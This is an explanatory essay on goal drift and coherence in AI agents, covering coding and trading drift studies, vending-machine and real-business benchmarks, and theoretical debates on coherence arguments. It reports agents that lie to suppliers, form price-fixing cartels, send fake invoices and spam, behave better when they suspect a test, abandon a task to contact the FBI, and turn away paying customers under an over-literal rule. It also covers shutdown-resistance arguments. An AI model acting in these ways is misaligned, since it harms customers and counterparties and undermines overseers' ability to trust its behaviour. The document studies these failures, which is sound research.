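Agents copying their own earlier behaviour can't be the only cause of drift. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents a rule and 12 requests to carry out. The code's comments contained arguments against the rule. When the rule put speed ahead of security, GPT-5 mini obeyed it at first but broke it in every run by the ninth request, whereas an agent copying its own behaviour would have kept obeying. When the rule put security first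 and the arguments were for speed, the model showed little drift.

Saebo and colleagues attribute the difference to values that models acquire in training. Arike and colleagues similarly found that pressure worked best when it appealed to helping people or avoiding harm. But the agents don't always drift towards caution. Grok Code Fast 1 broke a rule requiring it to anonymise user records when comments included arguments that raw data would be more useful. The experiments covered only three pairs of values, all related to safety, with ten runs in each condition.

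### Drift inherited from another agent

Newer models drift much less under pressure. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the stock-trading test with GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. With profit as the goal, all five showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure, while the older GPT-4o mini still drifted.

The researchers then had the newer models continue from the history of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. The system prompt still stated the original goal, but Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini mostly moved further from it. The versions of Claude and Gemini that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only the two GPT-5 models consistently recovered.

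This fits the copying explanation. A model that doesn't drift under pressure never creates a bad example to copy, but it may still copy one left by another agent. The models may also have taken 30 quarters of contrary investments as a sign that someone had approved the investments. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it used a single history from GPT-4o mini.

Recovery was harder after a temporary goal. Another model took over after GPT-4o mini had spent 32 quarters reducing emissions and then ten more in which it should have been maximising profit. GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently returned to the right portfolio within ten quarters. Most of the others put new money into profitable stocks but kept the old low-emission ones. In a separate test, GPT-5-mini recovered consistently when the prompt said that the requirement to use the whole budget included stocks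 it already held, and less well without that detail. An agent can therefore fail to undo earlier work because it misreads its instructions, as well as because its goal has drifted.

The results also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while staff urged them to treat the sickest first. When newer models took over a run that GPT-4o mini had started under this pressure, only Qwen3 showed notable drift. A drift score measures departure from the assigned goal, whether or not that goal is good, so an agent that began treating the sickest patients first would score badly here. The score does not measure the danger of holding firmly to a bad goal.

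### When a change of goal is not drift

An evaluator has to know who has the authority to change the agent's goal and whether they have changed it. For example, a new instruction from the company justifies a change of goal, but a complaint from a department manager does not.

Arike and colleagues designed their simulation with this in mind. They explain in an earlier version, *Technical Report* (2025), that the fund's management sent a message about every five quarters saying that no investments were available, partly to show the agent that management was present and would have told it if the strategy had changed. In Saebo and colleagues' experiment, it is less clear whether the instructions had changed. One comment in the code was presented as a mandatory privacy notice that took effect immediately. A human programmer who saw it might well stop and ask which instruction applied.

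Menon and colleagues also tested authorised goal changes. After the models had spent 15 quarters maximising profit, the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make minimising emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched, as did the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Qwen3 and the standard version of Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. The conversation did not mention the change, so these models may not have detected it. An agent that copies its past behaviour can therefore fail by keeping an old goal as well as by abandoning a current one, and a test that only rewards persistence would miss the first kind of failure.

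In another experiment, the system prompt set profit as the goal and a user message immediately told the agent to reduce emissions instead. The GPT-5 models always followed the system prompt, whereas Gemini and the standard version of Claude usually followed the user. Obeying the system prompt in this test did not reliably predict resistance to drift. Qwen3 obeyed it more often than Gemini or Claude but was among the models most prone to inheriting drift.

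### Losing the goal and losing its object

An agent can also remember its goal but apply it to the wrong thing. Suppose the company has told its agent to preserve the legal archive. The agent might delete the archive because it lost track of the instruction, or because it remembered the instruction but protected a folder with a similar name instead. Repeating the instruction would help in the first case. In the second, the agent needs a reliable link between the words "legal archive" and the right folder.

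Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, distinguishes commitment drift, in which an agent abandons its plan, from binding drift, in which it aims at the wrong object. To separate the two, Arjmandi built an agent for ARC-AGI-3 games in which ordinary code, rather than the language model, stores the plan and tracks which object each goal refers to. Arjmandi switched off each function in turn and compared the agent's actions with the plan the full system would have made. Without the stored plan, the rate at which the agent abandoned the full system's plan rose from 0 to 1, but it never aimed at the wrong object.

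The distinction is useful, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. With the plan switched off, the software still generated one for scoring but never showed it to the agent, so the agent could hardly have followed it. The result comes from one game with three runs per condition, and the score was defined in only two of the three runs without a plan. Binding drift never occurred, because the code checked where each action landed even when Arjmandi removed the reminders of what each goal referred to. The agent also completed no levels in 52 runs.

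Some of the trading agents fit neither category. They named the right goal and bought the right stocks, but they kept the stocks they had bought for the old goal.

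## Running a business over months

An agent told to run a shop and make money needs goal inference, adaptation and coherence. It has to judge which ways of making money the owner would accept, learn what customers buy and which suppliers are reliable, and remember what it ordered a month earlier. Several research groups have therefore tested agents by giving them small businesses to run, at first in simulation and later with real money.

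### The first vending-machine test

Backlund and Petersson built Vending-Bench in February 2025 at Andon Labs, their AI-testing company. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate one vending machine. It has to find wholesalers, order stock by email, fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Each job is easy, but doing them all reliably for months is hard. A run can last 2,000 messages and typically uses about 25 million tokens.

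A language model wrote the suppliers' replies, using real information about their products. A formula set each day's sales according to price, weekday, season and weather. The agent could search the web and send emails itself but had to ask a second agent to do physical jobs such as restocking. Each tool call advanced the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours. The agent saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, although it could keep unlimited notes in a scratchpad and two databases.

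The score was the agent's final net worth, counting cash and unsold stock at cost. Each model had five runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 and o3-mini $907, while the other seven models averaged less than $600. One person, who played for five hours through a chat interface, finished with $844. The comparison between the person and the models is rough, because the person's run covered 67 simulated days, while Sonnet kept selling until day 102 on average.

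Sonnet was also erratic. Its worst run ended with $476, and only three of its five runs made money. In its best run, it tracked its stock and average daily sales, and noticed that it sold more at weekends, which the human had missed.

### From a misread delivery date to the FBI

Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days and went wrong as follows:

1. The agent ordered stock and received an email with the expected delivery date.
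2. On the morning of that date, it assumed the goods had arrived and told the second agent to fill the machine. Deliveries could come later in the day, so the second agent found nothing to stock and reported errors.
3. The agent concluded that the system had failed. It also wrongly believed that the run would end after ten days without sales, when the actual condition was ten days without paying the fee.
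4. It searched for a support team that did not exist, wrote to an "Executive Team" and announced that the business was closing.
5. The $2 fee continued to leave its account. Since the agent thought it had closed the business, it wrote to the FBI to report an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime".
6. When the harness told it to continue its mission, it replied that the business was dead and that the matter was now one for law enforcement.

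Checking the storeroom again that afternoon would have solved the problem. The first mistake was in the agent's world model, and its goal was still intact. Coherence broke down later, when the agent began to act on its conclusion that the business had failed without checking whether it had.

Other models made the same mistake about deliveries but reacted differently. In its worst run, o3-mini began writing its tool calls as ordinary text, which had no effect, and continued for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before the goods arrived, then emailed the supplier legal threats every day, at one point giving one second's notice. A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up for hundreds of messages, then used the date on an old delivery email to infer that its goods had arrived after it first tried to stock them, and made some sales.

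Backlund and Petersson checked whether agents collapsed because their context windows had filled up. Across nine models, the average day sales stopped correlated only weakly with the average day the window became full (0.167). Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its window filled, while Haiku stopped 24 days before. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a 60,000-token window than with smaller ones.

These results make it unlikely that growing input alone caused the collapses, but forgetting could still have contributed to some of them. The harness truncated the agent's history, so an agent could lose a supplier's terms after a few weeks. Nine averages are also too few to rule out a moderate correlation. But forgetting is a poor explanation for the FBI case, because the agent was already looking for emergency contacts by its 190th message, in a run of 18 days, and Sonnet's window took 51 days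 to fill on average.

### A harder market and a full year

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent runs the vending machine for a simulated year unless it goes bankrupt first. Some suppliers now quote unreasonable prices or advertise one deal and deliver another, and even honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries can be late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. The agent also gets better tools for notes and reminders. Only the final bank balance counts, so the agent gets no credit for unsold stock.

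These changes make adaptation more important. An agent that keeps reordering from the same wholesaler will run out of stock when that wholesaler closes, and one that accepts every price it is quoted will overpay. A run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515. By mid-November Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken it with $16,484, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report on Andon Labs' results by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Andon Labs says the best agents all use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year and buy their stock cheaply.

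Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores, describes the test as measuring an agent's ability to stay coherent and run a business profitably. In 2025 coherence and profit were closely linked, because most agents stopped trading long before the end. Among agents that trade steadily for the whole year, differences in profit depend much more on how well they bargain. The balance has therefore become a weaker measure of coherence at the top of the ranking, although it still identifies agents that collapse.

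### Suspecting a test

Claude Fable 5.2 finished twelfth in November, with $9,628. 新智元 reports, citing Andon Labs, that the model recognised that it was in a test and recalled details from the paper about the test, including that each product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. When a supplier went out of business, the model interpreted this as a possible set-up. It also interpreted customers' complaints as test questions and questioned whether the businesses it dealt with were real.

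Fable 5.2 traded timidly. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Suppose two agents are equally coherent and never forget an order. Each sells 4,000 drinks a year at $2.50, but one pays $1.00 a drink and the other $1.40. After the machine's annual fee of $730, the first makes $5,270 and the second $3,670, or 30% less.

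Andon Labs said that unwillingness to take risks explained only part of the poor result. Fable 5.2 also had trouble remembering things. It still did better than its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which had averaged $5,422 in September. What Fable 5.2 remembered of the paper could even have helped it set prices.

Other evidence suggests that Fable 5.2 reacts to signs of a test more than earlier models do. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

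Anthropic has looked for the same effect inside its closely related model, Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity linked its suspicion of being tested to a choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gives little indication, as cheema points out, of whether the suspicion made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

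Suspicion could lower an agent's profits by making it timid and reduce its rate of misconduct by making it careful. Measuring the effect on profits would require running the same model with and without the suspicion, for example by changing the test so that it no longer matched the published paper. Fable 5.2's ranking alone can't show how it would trade for a real owner. Real suppliers also cheat and close down, so an agent that treats every case as a trick might do badly for a real owner too.

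### What accompanied the profits

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They compete for customers and may trade, but each is scored separately. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, as Futurism reported. The model also directed rivals to expensive suppliers and, several simulated months later, denied having done so.

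Opus 5 went further in July. It broke 11 agreements, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to an Andon Labs count relayed by TechFeed, a Japanese-language technology site. After dropping one agreement with Kimi K3, it said nothing for a week while its rivals undercut Kimi K3's prices. It also set up a wholesale business unprompted and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Five days earlier, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. Both findings can be correct, because Anthropic used its own audit scenarios and the Arena rewards competitive advantage.

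Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window when the model made the statement, or if the model's reasoning shows that it invented the figure on purpose. In one such lie, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00 for a soda when it was paying $1.35. It had asked its current supplier for the $1.00 price and been refused. The new supplier matched the false figure, which saved Opus 5.5 money.

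| Model | Average balance, playing alone | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
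| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about 30 times |

Misconduct can raise an agent's score, but the table shows that an agent can do very well without it. The most honest of the five models earned the most, and the one that invented whole price histories earned the least. The balance includes money gained by lying, so an evaluator has to read the emails to tell a good negotiator from a dishonest one.

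### Missing the limits or following the wording

The agent's instructions state that it will be judged solely on its "bank account balance" after a year of trading. In one version of the Arena, the prompt also included a threat to shut down poorly performing agents, according to the reference page *Andon Labs*, which summarises Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview.

The misconduct may be a failure of goal inference. A company that hires a manager to maximise profits doesn't add "without forming a cartel", because any competent manager knows that price-fixing is illegal and could ruin the company. On this reading, an agent that fixes prices has misread the request in the same way as one that deletes a legal archive to cut a cloud bill.

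Alternatively, the agent may have understood its instructions correctly. The word "solely" excludes every other standard, and Andon Labs says it clarified the scoring so that agents "know exactly what to optimize for". The simulated suppliers also try to cheat the agent. Bluffing in poker isn't considered dishonest, and an agent could reasonably conclude that this game allows bluffing too.

Adding "obey the law and do not lie" to the prompt would be sensible, but it would not show which account is right. The new instruction would improve the behaviour of an agent that had missed the limit, by telling it about the limit, and also of an agent that follows the prompt's wording.

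Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes written reasoning in which Claude Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". It had already recognised that price-fixing was off limits, so a failure to infer that limit can't explain why it considered the agreement. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs, compared with four of 12 for Opus 4.8.

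Simple obedience does not explain the models' behaviour well either. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it, though fraud might have been profitable. Opus 5.5 repeatedly turned down collusion while competing for profit, and GPT-6 Astra earned more than either model without lying. Taken literally, the instruction permitted misconduct but did not require it.

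Some agents seem to have known the limits and decided that they did not apply in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Claude World notes that Opus 4.6 had referred to "in-game time" and that Andon Labs was not particularly worried by its behaviour, given the setting. But this defence works only if models can tell simulated customers from real ones. According to TechFeed, Petersson has argued that nobody has shown that they can do this as reliably as people tell a video game from real life.

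Andon Labs also suggests that Fable 5 was more careful to avoid misconduct that is easy to detect than misconduct that does serious harm, since quiet collusion is harder to spot than fraud. It calls this speculation and warns against drawing strong conclusions from one evaluation. If any of these explanations is right, teaching the agent more about what owners want would not be enough. The agent would also have to respect limits it already knows about, even when breaking them does not lower its score.

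### Trading with real money

In mid-2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic began Project Vend, in which a version of Claude called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Over several weeks it managed stock, prices and customers' orders, but at first it lost money through an unwise discount scheme and other errors, according to IntuitionLabs. A year later, Petersson told Fortune (2026) that after six months the shop was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring", and that people probably couldn't do much better.

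Petersson's company runs the machines, so this is not an independent assessment. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that agents in its seven office vending machines chose the products, prices and suppliers, but its staff could restock the machines and help with orders for a fee. An office shop also has premises and regular customers from the first day. Running a café in Stockholm proved harder. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that Gemini lost $6,000 there before Andon Labs replaced it with a GPT model.

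Agents that had to find their own customers did much worse. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the agent took over a working iPhone app for 24 hours. The app gained five users and no new revenue, and cash fell from $350 to $250.50. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300, a computer and 72 hours, and told it to "make as much money as possible". None earned anything.

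These agents also misbehaved towards real people, which weakens the argument that agents misbehave only because their victims are simulated. Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers for over $12,000 for work it had not done, and Bottleneck Labs immediately cancelled the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from a public forum and sent them spam. The agents may still have doubted that these people were real.

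In December 2026 Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), a test with real customers. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Every business had a bank account, a debit card, web hosting, email and a way to take payments. This time the instructions explicitly barred the agents from approaching strangers with sales messages and required them to make refunds easy and deliver within 24 hours.

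| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything. *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (新智元, 2026) reports that Astra had calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy, and that Andon Labs attributed this conclusion more to pessimism than to data. An agent that did nothing at all would have lost nothing and beaten all 15. Caution therefore raised Astra's ranking in this test, although it lowered Fable 5.2's in Vending-Bench 2.

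Astra also applied the 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. The rule was presumably meant to ensure that customers got what they paid for, and Astra may have understood this and still preferred the safest reading. But an owner who asks an agent to run a business wants it to serve customers, even if the agent would rank higher on short-term profit by turning them away.

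The agents also differed in honesty. Neon twice invented a date of birth on a sign-up form and promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable 5.2 refused to give a false date of birth. This dishonesty was on a smaller scale than the fake invoices in Bottleneck Labs' experiment, possibly because the rules excluded some of the worst tactics. The two experiments used different models and conditions, so it is unclear whether the rules made the difference.

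### What 77 hours can show

New businesses often spend money before they earn any. Suppose one spends $300 on a website and advertising in its first three days, then makes a profit of $10 a day. It looks like a failure after three days, breaks even after 33 and is $3,320 ahead after a year. An agent that spends nothing looks better after three days but stays at zero. A short test therefore penalises investment. For example, Fable 5.2's funeral-programme service had the highest revenue of any business in MMM-Bench, $338, but also the largest loss, $503.

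Fable 5.2 might have done better with more time to improve its advertising. Only 1.7% of people who clicked on its adverts bought something, whereas Faisal gives about 4% as typical for businesses run by people. At 4%, assuming the same average sale and no extra costs, its revenue would have risen by about $944, nearly covering the $1,013 its five businesses lost in total. The test can't show whether it would have learned to reach 4%.

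A profit after 77 hours would have been equally hard to interpret. The businesses launched on 30 November, and one that sold Christmas decorations or phone calls from Santa could do well for a few weeks and then have no customers in January. Customers might also ask for refunds after the test ended. With only 12 sales in total, a few more buyers could have changed the result for any one business.

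The published losses also leave out the cost of running the models. In Vending-Bench 2, running GPT-6 Astra for a simulated year cost $810 in fees, and running GPT-6 Sol cost $104. These fees are small compared with the models' simulated profits but large for a business with $1,000. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents used about $2,800 worth of computing and spent only $360 on actual purchases.

Tests in real businesses produce convincing evidence, but researchers can't rerun the same week with a different model. Andon Labs has tried to combine the realism of these tests with the repeatability of simulations, where agents may notice that they are being simulated. ZenML describes the company's "digital clones", which copy the state of a real business into a simulation and let an agent continue from there. Researchers can then give several models the same stock, customers and unfinished orders and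 compare what each does next.

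## Whether coherence makes a mistaken goal more dangerous

Coherence helps an agent finish what it starts, whether or not its goal is the right one. Suppose an agent is cutting the cloud bill, its only goal is to reduce the bill, and destroying the legal archive takes ten steps, such as obtaining permissions, removing a lock and deleting each backup. If the agent has a 90% chance at each step of still pursuing the same goal, it will complete all ten 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it will complete them 90% of the time. But if a single command deletes the archive, an erratic agent can do as much damage as a persistent one.

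Some AI safety researchers expect future agents that can do long, hard tasks to pursue a goal persistently, and think it may well be the wrong goal. Others expect agents to take their goals from their instructions, or to fail in ways that serve no goal.

### An argument from long tasks

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, argued for the first view in 2023:

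1. Anyone attempting a long task in the real world will meet obstacles that nobody could have listed in advance.
2. An agent that turns to a new target at each obstacle won't reach the old one. To succeed reliably, it has to get round each obstacle and return to its original target.
3. An agent that brings about the same outcome from many starting points, despite many obstacles, "wants" that outcome in a behavioural sense. This implies nothing about feelings. A blender doesn't want to blend apples, but people might start to say it did if it tipped out some oranges, fetched apples from the pantry and plugged itself in.
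4. The outcome need not be the one its makers trained it for or asked for. Evolution favoured humans who left descendants, but humans want things like good meals and warm nights, and they invented birth control.
5. For an agent that is good at getting round obstacles, an attempt to shut it down is one more obstacle.

Soares called the link between long tasks and wanting almost tautological, and the first three steps mostly describe an agent that adapts while keeping its goal. The danger comes from the fourth step, for which Soares admitted giving even less argument.

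Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI models from human feedback, replied that language models already fit this definition of wanting. A model asked how to achieve something proposes methods, adapts them to obstacles and, with the right tools, often succeeds. But the user can change its aim by changing the prompt. Christiano argued that the case for serious risk depends on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants, and that an AI's success at long tasks doesn't imply that they can't. He did see a danger in systems that earn high reward in many different settings, because they are particularly likely to want reward itself, or something that consistently goes with it.

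Others argued that an agent might want its goal only for as long as the task lasts. A person can pursue a goal for months without devoting their life to it, and a pie company can close when pies stop making money, without fighting to survive. One suggestion was to train an agent for a six-month project by having people rate its work an hour at a time. The agent might then learn to choose actions that look good to the rater without coming to prefer a particular outcome for the project, though it might also do the project less well.

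Soares had already answered a related proposal, to build an AI that only gives advice. Even chess has too many possible continuations for an adviser to write out a full plan at the start. People would have to keep consulting it as events unfolded, so it would still need the right aim.

Events since then mostly favour Christiano on this point. Agents now complete software tasks that take a person a week, and they still generally take their goals from their prompts. In Menon and colleagues' trading test, most models, though not all, switched goals when the system prompt changed. This evidence doesn't show what would happen if training had given an agent a goal that no prompt could change. An agent can also do permanent harm while pursuing a temporary goal. For example, an agent that tries to cut the cloud bill for only six weeks can still delete the archive in the second week.

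### What cyclic preferences cost

Some researchers have tried to support the first view with mathematics. In their arguments, "coherence" usually means that an agent's preferences are consistent with one another at one moment, not that its actions serve one goal over time.

Suppose an agent prefers a data centre in Frankfurt to one in Oslo, Dublin to Frankfurt, and Oslo to Dublin. It will pay $1 each time it moves to a centre it prefers. Starting in Oslo, it moves to Frankfurt, then to Dublin, then back to Oslo, and has spent $3. If it starts with $99 and keeps moving this way, it will have no money left after 33 rounds.

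Philosophers call this a money pump. Levy (2014) explains in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic* that the argument uses the agent's vulnerability to exploitation to show that cyclic preferences are irrational. A long-standing objection is that an agent can keep these preferences and still avoid exploitation, for example by refusing the third trade.

The best-known theorem in this area, proved by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, concerns preferences between lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. It has four conditions:

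- completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them;
- transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z;
- independence: mixing both lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one the agent prefers;
- continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mixture of them.

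An agent's preferences meet all four conditions exactly when there is a utility function *u*, which gives each outcome a number, such that

the agent likes X at least as much as Y ⇔ E[*u*(X)] ≥ E[*u*(Y)]

Some people argue that any agent without a utility function will sometimes choose an option that is worse by its own standards. Since a sufficiently advanced AI agent would not do this, they conclude that it must maximise expected utility. They often add that such an agent would probably acquire resources and resist being shut down.

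### Every policy maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that maximising expected utility is too easy a test. For any policy, an observer can define a utility function by

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise

Any policy perfectly maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches maximises the utility of twitching in exactly that way. Even an agent that pays to travel from Oslo back to Oslo maximises a function that values the round trip. Shah expected people to build goal-directed agents, but for practical reasons unrelated to coherence theorems. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that coherence is consistent with any behaviour.

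*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's reasoning technically sound but argues that it overlooks an important connection between coherent preferences and goals. Another reply argues that training provides such a connection. If developers reward an agent for where it ends up and how much money it has left, training will tend to eliminate expensive round trips, even though some utility function would value them. Grace (2021) also disputes Shah's conclusion in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, arguing that there is a pressure towards goal-directedness.

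Shah agreed that goal-directed behaviour follows if there is also a reason to expect the agent to care about outcomes. The two sides therefore disagree less than the titles of their work suggest. The theorem describes how an agent with preferences about outcomes should choose, but whether an agent has such preferences depends on how developers train and use it.

### Preferences with gaps

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed an earlier step of the argument. Thornley reviewed the theorems that people cite and found none that proves an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid choices that are worse by its own standards.

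Thornley's main example concerns completeness. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If they still have no preference after the dollar is added, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which completeness rules out.

A gap in an agent's preferences seems to allow a money pump. The agent could trade the egg and the dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. Its preferences permit both trades without requiring them. Thornley's agent avoids the loss by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Because it has already turned down the egg with the dollar, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. Thornley shows that this rule defeats every money pump for completeness without making the agent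 act against its preferences. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming and that it can reason backwards from them.

One critic replied that an agent with no preference between two things shouldn't mind swapping them, so an exploiter can use the gaps in its preferences to complete a cycle of trades. This works against an agent that considers each trade afresh, but not against one that follows Thornley's rule. The rule requires the agent to remember what it has turned down, which a language-model agent may forget after a compaction. Another critic thought completeness a reasonable assumption and asked for a realistic example of a powerful, useful system without it. Thornley's argument therefore shows that an advanced agent could have incomplete preferences without being exploitable, but not that developers are likely to build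 one.

### Keeping the skill and missing the target

The best-known example of a capable agent pursuing something its makers didn't intend comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play it, giving them 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

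When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it often missed the coin and ran to the end. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The reward in training was correct, but getting the coin and reaching the end had always happened together, so the researchers could not tell from the agent's success which of the two it had learned to pursue.

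More varied training reduced the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin more often if its position had sometimes been random in training. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that placing the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training was enough for agents to find it anywhere in new levels. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that another agent learned to pursue the coin after practising without rewards in levels where the coin had moved.

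These were small networks trained on a single game. A language-model agent can receive its goal in words, so it doesn't have to infer the goal from rewards. But what it learned in training can still conflict with its instructions. Arghal and colleagues' model sometimes fetched a useless key, and Saebo and colleagues' programming agents dropped a rule that put speed ahead of security. Some models also kept up price-fixing for months in business simulations, though an instruction to maximise a bank balance may have encouraged them. These cases are milder than the one Soares described, since none involved an agent resisting its operators to protect a goal of its own.

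### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Agents may also fail without pursuing any goal. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), an AI researcher, pointed out that people who fear misaligned AI usually assume that a superintelligent system will also be "supercoherent", although humans are intelligent and often undermine themselves. In a survey, Sohl-Dickstein had one group rank AI models, animals, humans and organisations by intelligence, and another rank them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Critics replied that the questions did not distinguish pursuing goals well from having a single simple goal, a standard by which a thermostat is more coherent than Google.

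Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, took up the idea with measurements of AI models' errors. They divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the distance between a model's average result and the right one. Variance is how much its results differ when it repeats the same task.

Suppose two agents repeatedly decide whether to keep or delete each of the same ten folders, scoring 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a mistake. The first always gets the same two folders wrong. The second gets each folder wrong one time in five, at random. Both are wrong 20% of the time, so each has an average squared error of 0.2. The first agent's results never vary, so its incoherence is zero. The second averages 0.8 on every folder, which gives a squared bias of 0.04, a variance of 0.16 and an incoherence of 80%.

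The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science, general knowledge, software repair and AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. In every case, errors were more incoherent on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Such questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were more incoherent.

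Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general-knowledge questions of every difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed the same or rose with model size, although this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned to identify the target faster than they learned to reach it reliably.

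Combining several attempts reduces variance but not bias. If the second folder-sorting agent averaged four independent attempts, its variance would fall from 0.16 to 0.04 and its incoherence from 80% to 50%. Combining attempts worked for o4-mini on science questions, but it is much less useful for an agent whose first attempt may already have deleted the folder. Giving models a larger reasoning budget also helped slightly, except with Sonnet 4.

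Hägele and colleagues infer from these results that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They still expect consistent errors when developers train a model towards a badly chosen goal, and they recommend more research on that problem. They did not measure such errors because their tests had clear right answers.

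### Objections to the measure

Critics objected that a share of error doesn't measure how much error there is or how dangerous it is. If the second folder-sorting agent improved from 80% to 99% accuracy on every folder, its error would fall from 0.2 to 0.01, but its incoherence would rise from 80% to 99%. A broken model that always gave the same wrong answer would count as perfectly coherent, while a good poker player who varies their play to be unpredictable might count as incoherent.

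The researchers accepted that their wording had caused confusion, and revised their blog post to refer to "error incoherence" and to make clear that it is separate from a model's overall error rate. Error incoherence also differs from behavioural coherence, because it compares separate attempts at a task instead of the actions within one. An agent could choose a different wrong goal each time it started a task and then pursue that goal consistently for weeks. One commenter thought such an agent would be unstable, because whatever made its first choice random would probably make it choose again later. But an agent that wrote its goal in a file and kept rereading the file could avoid this.

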